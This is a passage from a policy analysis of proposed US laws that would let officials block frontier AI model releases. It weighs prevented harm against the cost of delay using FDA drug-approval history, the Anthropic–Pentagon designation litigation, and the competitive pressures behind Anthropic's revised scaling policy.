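| Override only state laws on catastrophic risk | Probably suspended too, since catastrophic risk is what the ban addresses |
| Set a minimum, as in the late-2026 proposals | Stands if it is stricter than federal law |
| Pass no federal law | Stands, unless it violates the Constitution |

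A federal minimum would still need careful wording. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court blocked a state lawsuit over a car without an airbag, even though the federal statute expressly preserved liability under state law. Federal regulators had deliberately let manufacturers choose among several safety devices, and the suit would have removed that choice. Unless Congress said plainly that states may block an approved model, Calder could similarly argue that federal approval of Heron was a deliberate decision to allow it.

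A state ban would also affect a hosted service and published weights differently. Calder could block hosted-service customers in one state and keep selling Heron everywhere else, but it could not keep published weights out of that state. A ban in one large state could therefore, in practice, stop publication nationwide. Calder would then argue that the state had exceeded the constitutional limits on regulating commerce far beyond its own territory.

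### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

Critics of laws that let officials block AI deployments fear that officials will use this power against companies they dislike. The clearest American evidence comes from a dispute over military contracts.

The Pentagon, which the government now calls the Department of War, had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024 under terms that prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025, it asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but not those two. On 24 February 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to accept. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide its services.

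Anthropic publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with it. The Pentagon then formally designated Anthropic under two statutes. Anthropic had to sue twice because a different court reviews designations under each statute.

On 27 August, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found for Anthropic on most of its claims in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Less than a month later, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit upheld the parallel designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

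| Question | California court | Appeals court in Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Whose sabotage does the statute cover? | That of "an adversary" | That of "any person" |
| Could the Pentagon treat Anthropic as a risk? | No | Yes |
| Why did the government act? | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Was a hearing after the decision enough? | No | Yes |

The different statutes explain part of the conflict, but the courts also disagreed about the government's motive. The California court pointed to officials' attacks on Anthropic's "arrogance" and "rhetoric". It also cited an email of 4 March, the day after the formal designation, in which a senior Pentagon official told the company that a deal was "very close". It saw no sign that officials genuinely feared sabotage. The appeals majority, quoted at length in Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation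 Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), replied that Anthropic had argued for AI safety for years without any retaliation, and that the Pentagon acted only when negotiations failed. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought the statute did not authorise the designation. She did not rule on the free-speech claim.

On 13 October Anthropic petitioned the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018. In early December the court had apparently not yet decided on the petition, and the appeals ruling stood.

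The designation concerned what the government and its contractors may buy. Claude stayed on sale to the public, so this was not a deployment ban, and courts may well give officials less freedom to keep a product from everyone than to choose their own suppliers. But the case shows how a vague standard can be misused. At the hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, two judges suggested that AI's unpredictability helped justify the label, and one called the technology "a fundamental black box", which is true of every frontier model. The California court noted that the government had conceded Claude was no riskier in this respect than its rivals. If a law let officials block any model that might behave unpredictably, they could choose their target for other reasons and still have a legal ground.

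A published pass mark protects a company whose model passes, since officials cannot easily block a model with a three-point gain when the limit is a ten-point gain. It protects a company less if its model fails, even if the model is acceptably safe. If officials may waive a fail, they can excuse their friends and enforce the rule against their critics, who will struggle to prove a bad motive because their models did fail. The law should therefore allow no waivers, or require a public explanation for each one.

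### Safeguards and what they cost in speed

Mark and Scher draw four safeguards from the case law: clear standards, prompt decisions, court review, and a burden of proof on the government. These safeguards would also make misuse harder. Conner's proposals for the White House review, described earlier, add public disclosure of each restriction.

Publishing criteria delays the start by seven or eight months if the agency has to go through the full rulemaking process, and each change takes about as long. The criteria add almost no time to each decision. Congress could avoid most of the initial delay by letting the agency publish temporary criteria at once and take comments afterwards.

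A deadline stops officials from blocking an application by never ruling on it, but it may force them to decide before the tests are finished. If the agency misses the deadline, the law could let the developer ask a judge to order a decision within a short period, such as two weeks, instead of allowing automatic release.

Written reasons take perhaps a few days to prepare, though they are of little use if nobody checks them. The Pentagon's designation letter included the required statement that less intrusive measures were not reasonably available, but the California court found nothing in the record showing which measures officials had considered.

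Independent review causes the most delay if it comes before the order. In the earlier example, it left Heron's flaw open to attackers for 18 days longer than an agency's order did. Review after the order doesn't delay the government, but any mistake in the order harms the company while it waits. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the appeals court refused in April to suspend the designation, so it stayed in force for more than six months before the judges ruled on whether it was lawful.

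Most blocking powers also need an emergency exception, and officials who want to avoid the other safeguards will be tempted to use it. The statute behind the appeals case lets the Pentagon delay notice when it finds an urgent national security interest, and the majority accepted notice after the decision. A law on AI models could let an emergency order take effect immediately but expire after 14 days unless a judge extends it. An official with a weak case could then keep a model off the market for two weeks at most.

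## Weighing prevented harm against delay

Banning a safe model for even two weeks does some damage, and banning it for a year does much more. A ban is worthwhile if the harm it prevents outweighs what people lose while they wait.

### The decision rule

Suppose releasing a model would cause a harm of size *H* with probability *p*, and blocking it would prevent that harm but deprive society of a benefit of size *B*. The expected harm is *pH*, so the government should block the model when *pH* > *B*, or equivalently when *p* > *B*/*H*.

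In an invented example, keeping Heron off the market for a year would cost Calder and its customers $2 billion, and releasing it might cause a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected harm from release equals the cost of delay when the probability of catastrophe is 0.2%. If the probability is 0.1%, the expected harm is $1 billion and Heron should go on sale. If it is 1%, the expected harm is $10 billion and the government should block the release.

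The benefit is easier to estimate than the harm, since sales roughly indicate what customers would lose. Estimating the harm requires putting a dollar value on deaths. At $10 million a life, $1 trillion corresponds to 100,000 deaths. If the worst plausible harm were $100 billion, the threshold would rise to 2%.

The rule also treats one loss of $1 trillion as no worse than 500 separate losses of $2 billion, although a society can recover from the small losses more easily. If people regard the single loss as ten times worse than its dollar value, the threshold falls to 0.02%. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), which weighs faster growth from AI against the risk of catastrophe, found its results "extremely sensitive" to how averse humanity is to risk.

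### When tests cannot tell 0.1% from 1%

The two probabilities in the example lead to opposite decisions, but a safety test may be unable to tell them apart. The earlier estimate of Heron's risk ranged from about 1 in 2,700 to 1 in 4, much wider than the gap between these two probabilities.

If both figures are equally likely, the average probability is 0.55% and the expected harm is $5.5 billion, so the government should block Heron. If the true figure is 0.1%, blocking it costs $1 billion more than releasing it. If the true figure is 1%, releasing it costs $8 billion more than blocking it. Release is therefore better only if the higher figure has less than a one in nine chance of being right. At even odds, a test that settled the question would be worth up to $500 million, because half the time it would allow a release that saves $1 billion.

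Critics can object that this reasoning justifies blocking almost any new model, because the assumed harm is enormous and nobody can prove that its probability is below 0.2%. The best reply, as with a ban on open weights, is that a prohibition should require a demonstrated danger, so that the estimated probability is based on some evidence.

### Learning during a delay

So far the example has assumed that the government decides once for the whole year. Suppose instead that a one-month trial would reveal the true figure, and that the higher figure has only a 5% chance of being right. The average probability is then 0.145%, so the simple rule favours release. If the risk and the cost of delay both build up evenly over the year, Calder's options compare as follows.

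| What Calder does | Expected cost over the year |
|---|---|
| Publishes the weights at once | $1.45 billion |
| Waits for the trial, then releases Heron only if the risk is 0.1% | $1.13 billion |
| Sells access during the trial, and withdraws Heron if the risk is 1% | $1.08 billion |
| Keeps Heron off the market all year | $2 billion |

Waiting a month saves about $320 million compared with publishing the weights immediately, since nobody can recall them if the trial goes badly. For a hosted service, selling during the trial is slightly cheaper than waiting, because Calder can still withdraw Heron. Waiting is cheaper for the service too if the chance of the higher figure is above one in nine, or if the first attack would do most of the harm before Calder could withdraw Heron.

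Waiting has value here only because the trial produces an answer. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary of work by the economist Joshua Gans, similarly argues that the reason to pause AI is to learn about its harms during the pause. If people discover a harm mainly by using a product, a long delay may teach them little. A legislator should therefore ask what testers will do with the time. A ban that lasts until Calder has fixed a known flaw makes use of the time, while a fixed six-month wait with no trial may not.

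Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, study a regulator who can learn about a technology both by waiting and by letting it spread, but the spread can't be reversed. They prove that the best guarantee comes from capping how far the technology may expand in each period and adjusting the cap as evidence arrives. Under such a cap, Calder might have to sell Heron to 10,000 customers before it could sell to a million. The cap works even if the company knows more than the regulator and gains more from success than society does. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, also find that gradual adoption is best when society can learn about the risks over time. They find that faster progress is a reason to adopt a technology more slowly if the damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity.

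### What drug approval cost

Drug regulation is the best-studied case of a government keeping products off the market until they pass a test. From 1938, American companies had to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new drug was safe. In 1962 Congress also required them to prove that the drug worked, gave the FDA control over human trials, and removed the deadline for the agency's decision.

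In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, Peltzman (1973) asked whether patients gained from the 1962 drug amendments. Companies had introduced an average of 41.5 drugs with new chemical formulas a year from 1951 to 1962, but only 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. To estimate how many they would have introduced without the amendments, he used data from 1948 to 1962 to relate the number of new drugs to prescription sales and spending on doctors about two years earlier. His equation predicted about 41 new drugs a year after 1962, and he attributed the whole shortfall to the law.

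The shortfall would not matter if the missing drugs were useless. Peltzman reasoned that doctors would gradually stop prescribing drugs that did not work, so if many new drugs were useless, demand for them should have fallen in the years after their launch. Before 1962 it had barely fallen, which suggested that few were useless. He then used prices and market shares to estimate how much more the drugs were worth to patients than they cost.

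| Effect of the 1962 amendments | Peltzman's estimate per year |
|---|---|
| Benefits lost from missing drugs | $300–400 million |
| Higher prices from weaker competition | About $50 million |
| Money saved on ineffective drugs | At most about $140 million, or $56 million if doctors learn from experience |

Overall, he compared the law to a tax of 5–10% on the $5 billion that Americans spent on prescriptions each year.

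### The dispute over Peltzman's study

The study met a hostile reception in Congress. Seidman's *The Politics of Policy Analysis* describes 1973 Senate hearings at which Senator Gaylord Nelson told Peltzman that his case failed unless he could name a valuable drug that Americans lacked. Peltzman replied that he was not a pharmacologist, and that many of the missing drugs had never existed. FDA officials said that the number of important new drugs had not fallen, that any lag came from requiring proper tests, and that nobody could put a dollar value on a child born without arms or legs. They also said the system's benefits outweighed its costs, but did not measure either.

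The pharmacologist William Wardell supplied examples that Peltzman had not, by comparing the drugs available in Britain and the United States. He concluded that Americans had lost more than they gained from stricter rules. In 1974 the head of the FDA's drugs bureau withdrew the agency's earlier claim that Americans were missing nothing, though he still opposed repealing the amendments.

Other economists doubted that the law explained the whole decline. Stanley Lebergott argued that thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects, had made doctors and companies more cautious, and that new drugs would have declined even "if the entire FDA staff had gone fishing". Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas tried to separate these causes in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* by using Britain as a control. Over the 1960s, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold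 in the United States and threefold in Britain, where the rules were looser. Assuming that regulation caused none of the British decline, they estimated that the American amendments had multiplied the cost of each new drug by between 1.8 and 2.3, which was more than a third of the total increase.

Peltzman's evidence on quality is also more mixed than his conclusion. By his own count, the American Medical Association's reviewers had some doubt about 16 of 80 drugs from 1960–62, but only 9 of 94 from 1964–70. He considered the resulting savings too small to change his conclusion. *Peltzman Revisited* (Mulligan, 2022) supports him on the harm caused by delay, finding that the accelerated approval of vaccines in 2020 had "unprecedented net benefits". The later work thus supports a weaker version of Peltzman's main finding, in which compulsory testing substantially reduced innovation but was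 not the only cause of the decline.

### Matching the standard to the danger

Changing how strict a test is, rather than repealing it, can also reduce the harm it causes. Drug trials normally allow a 2.5% chance of approving a drug that does not work. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, asked how strict this standard should be for each disease. Their method uses data on how much death and disability a disease causes to estimate the harm from approving a useless drug with side effects and the harm from rejecting a good one. It also counts the patients who receive a useless treatment during the trial. It then finds the trial size and pass mark with the lowest expected harm. Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) set out an earlier version of the method in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*

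For pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly, Isakov and colleagues put the best false-positive rate (the chance of approving an ineffective drug) at between 23.9% and 27.8%, about ten times the usual standard. The rate is that high because a dying patient loses little by trying a drug that fails, compared with never getting one that works. For prostate cancer, which is less deadly, the best rate is 1.2% to 1.5%, so the usual standard is too lenient.

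An AI law could likewise set different pass marks for different dangers. With the same $2 billion cost of delay, blocking deployment to prevent a cyberattack that would do $20 billion of damage is justified only if the attack's probability is above 10%. For the trillion-dollar catastrophe, the threshold is 0.2%.

### Where the comparison with drugs fails

Peltzman measured the effect of requiring companies to prove that drugs work. A ban on dangerous AI models is closer to the 1938 safety rule, under which the FDA kept thalidomide off the market before that requirement existed. His figures are evidence that a demanding approval process discourages new products, but they don't show that a safety test does more harm than good.

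The American thalidomide cases are closer to the AI incidents of 2026 than to an unsafe release, because the harm occurred during testing. A law that blocks sales can still miss such harm. Seidman reports that the manufacturer had given doctors more than 2.5 million tablets for loosely supervised "experimental" use, and that ten babies were born with deformities after their mothers took tablets from American sources.

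The harm from a drug falls mostly on the people who take it, usually on a doctor's advice. Heron could help one customer kill thousands of people who had never heard of it. The market tests that Peltzman relied on would miss most of that harm, and customers' demand might not fall at all.

Isakov and colleagues' method also requires data from many drugs, each tested on many patients, but AI regulators have no comparable record of catastrophes.

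Political pressure may also work differently for AI than for drugs. The FDA's commissioner complained in the 1970s that Congress had held many hearings on drugs the agency approved but none on its failure to approve one. Patients injured by a drug can testify, but those who died waiting for a better one are hard to identify. Seidman infers that regulators will tend to be too strict, but adds that they can be too lenient when the victims of weak rules are the ones who are hard to identify. Nobody can name the victims of an AI catastrophe before it happens, while a company whose launch is delayed can complain loudly. After a catastrophe, regulators might become as cautious as the FDA.

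*Certified Safe* (2024) recommends seriously considering FDA-like approval regulation for frontier models, but says significant work must be done before it can be effective.

### The argument from competition

Supporters of a ban can accept that delay has drawbacks and still argue that companies will delay too little without a law. The table shows an invented example in which a company, Calder, and one rival each choose whether to hold back a risky model. It lists Calder's profit for each combination of choices.

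| | Rival holds back | Rival releases |
|---|---|---|
| Calder holds back | $5 billion | $0 |
| Calder releases | $6 billion | $1 billion |

The companies share $10 billion equally if they make the same choice, but a company that releases alone takes $8 billion of it. Each release also costs both companies $2 billion in expected accidents, lawsuits and lost trust. Calder earns $1 billion more by releasing, whatever its rival does. The rival faces the same choice, so both release and earn $1 billion each. Under a law that made both hold back, each would earn $5 billion.

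The result depends on how much of the harm the companies bear. If each release cost both companies more than $3 billion, each would hold back voluntarily. Developers of frontier models could not pay for most of the damage from a catastrophe, so the first case is probably more realistic for the largest risks.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, is the clearest real test of this argument. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version, from September 2023, committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The new version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect on 24 February 2026 without that commitment.

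In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons:

- **Unclear thresholds.** Models had come close to the policy's capability thresholds, but the company often could not tell whether they had crossed them. They passed most quick biology tests, so Anthropic could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests did not prove that it was high. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and stronger models arrived before such studies finished.
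- **Little government action.** Policy had shifted towards competitiveness and growth, and federal discussion of safety had made little progress.
- **Safeguards beyond one company's reach.** Anthropic cited a RAND report that calls protection against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible" and likely to need help from national security agencies.

The company also argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (quoted in Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". The chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no company could slow down alone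 without regulation.

Anthropic has replaced the pause with two sets of safeguards, one that it will adopt whatever others do and one that it recommends for the whole industry. It also publishes safety goals, which it calls public targets rather than "hard commitments", and issues a risk report every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances.

Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many close observers think Anthropic broke its word, and that some now regard any laboratory's safety commitments as worthless. He considers competitive pressure an oversimplified but not wrong explanation.

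The decision supports the argument from competition, with qualifications. Anthropic changed the policy before it reached the levels where it expected safeguards to be hardest to implement, so nobody learned how damaging a long pause would have been. A company also has an obvious interest in blaming its rivals. A law would not solve the problem of unclear thresholds, because a regulator reading the same biology results would be just as unsure.

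Companies have also shown some restraint without a law. Anthropic says its policy led it to build better filters against biological and chemical misuse at reasonable cost, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. OpenAI paused some of its training twice in 2026, for two weeks and then for eleven days. Companies seem to keep voluntary commitments when doing so is cheap or the delay is brief. A ban matters most when a delay would be expensive, the situation in which Anthropic withdrew its promise.

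### Rivals abroad and open-weight models

A national law solves the problem only among companies that need the national market. If Calder holds Heron back and a foreign laboratory publishes an equally dangerous model six months later, a year-long ban prevents only about half of that year's harm. If the cost of the delay stays the same, the threshold in the trillion-dollar example then doubles to 0.4%. This case is realistic because the best open-weight models come from China and are some months behind the best American ones.

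Drug regulators face a similar problem. Mulligan argues that any assessment of the FDA must count patients who turn to unapproved and possibly unsafe treatments while they wait. Some of Heron's customers would likewise turn to a foreign model, perhaps one with weaker safeguards. Switching would reduce their losses from the ban, but not Calder's.

A country with a larger lead over its rivals can wait longer. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) uses an estimate by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that the leading country is four to eight months ahead of its closest rival. The rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. Gan therefore asks whether a laboratory can keep the monthly risk of catastrophe below a ceiling of about 1% without falling more than a year behind schedule.

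In his scenario, development at full speed takes 18 months, and the laboratory has at most 30. Without new safety research, its final model would carry about 57 times the permitted risk. The laboratory would have to halve that risk nearly six times, which would take about 17 months at 2.9 months per halving, even if all its computation went to safety research. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as the scenario assumes, no policy can meet both the risk limit and the 30-month deadline.

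The plan that Gan examines most closely puts safety research first. Because the laboratory's computing power quadruples each year, waiting a year lets it repeat its original research with an eighth of its computation instead of half, and spend much of the rest on safety. At the lowest safety research productivity for which this works, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value of five years of services. These figures are illustrations, not predictions, because the inputs are forecasters' judgments. They also describe a slowdown in development, which is broader than a ban on release. Still, they show that whether the prevented harm justifies the delay depends on how fast safety research works, which nobody has measured.

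Supporters of a ban have a good reply when the delay is short. A lead of four to eight months allows time for the three weeks Calder needed to build a better filter, and for software companies to repair flaws that its model could exploit.

For a ban lasting years, only an international agreement would answer the objection. Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, has proposed a framework that includes American-led cooperation on common standards. Chinese interest in such standards is possible, since a report with contributors from Alibaba Cloud and Baidu recommended testing dangerous capabilities against thresholds before deployment.

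### Fixed costs and small companies

The fixed costs that burden small companies most can grow over time, as they did in drug approval. According to Seidman, the drug company Parke-Davis submitted 27 pages for one new drug in 1938 and about 72,000 for another in 1968. Grabowski and colleagues cite an estimate that the cost of developing a new drug rose from $1.2 million to $11.5 million between 1962 and 1972, though regulation was only one reason.

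Some products never reach the market. A drug for a rare disease may never earn back the cost of its trials, and the same could happen to a specialised AI model. If a review costs $5 million and a model for a small scientific field would earn $3 million, nobody will release it. Competition suffers too, although Peltzman found it hard to explain the 1962 drug amendments as a disguised cartel for drug companies.

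Supporters can reply that training a frontier model is already too expensive for most small companies. Heron's computation cost $150 million, so a $5 million review adds only about 3%. This reply will weaken as algorithms improve. If the computation needed to train an equally capable model falls by two-thirds each year, training one would cost about $17 million after two years, and the review would add 30%. The quick screening test suggested earlier would then matter much more to small companies.

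### Who holds which view

The main participants disagree less about whether frontier AI is dangerous than about who should be able to stop a release.

| Who | What they propose | Concern they stress |
|---|---|---|
| Cantwell | No release until an independent audit confirms that a model meets federal standards | Catastrophic risk |
| Senator Adam Schiff | Approval before release | Failure of self-regulation |
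| Representatives Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer | No release of models that fail government standards | A national minimum that states can exceed |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation and its allies | Binding standards set by government, and independent evaluation before deployment | Companies writing their own rules |
| Representatives Obernolte and Trahan | Disclosure, private verifiers and emergency orders | Oversight of advanced AI without general approval |
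| Anthropic | A court-ordered block in an emergency | Rivals that would not pause |
| OpenAI | Federal evaluation before release, without a power to block | Government review becoming a permanent default |
| White House, in its June order | Voluntary review | "Overly burdensome regulation" |
| David Sacks | No compute threshold as low as 10²⁵ operations | Costs for smaller developers |

The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026) sets out a framework that comes close to a ban tied directly to a failed test. Experts at the National Institute of Standards and Technology would write measurable standards, with specialised ones for open-source models. Cantwell's framework is a list of principles and not yet a bill.

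Schiff makes the competition argument when he calls for rules that bind every company, "not simply those who agree" to them. He also shares two of the opponents' worries, saying that regulation should not lock in monopolies and that the country must not lose ground to China and its companies.

Obernolte and Trahan chose a middle course in their June draft. According to American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*, the draft's supporters argued that one national standard would help innovation. The Forum questions whether transparency and accountability are enough for risks that are hard to anticipate.

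The companies' proposals are weaker than the competition argument implies they should be. If Anthropic cannot pause because its rivals would continue, it needs a law that would make them pause too. Its draft bill would force a pause only after the government had persuaded a court that a catastrophe was imminent, and OpenAI's blueprint would let a rival release its model regardless of what the evaluators found.
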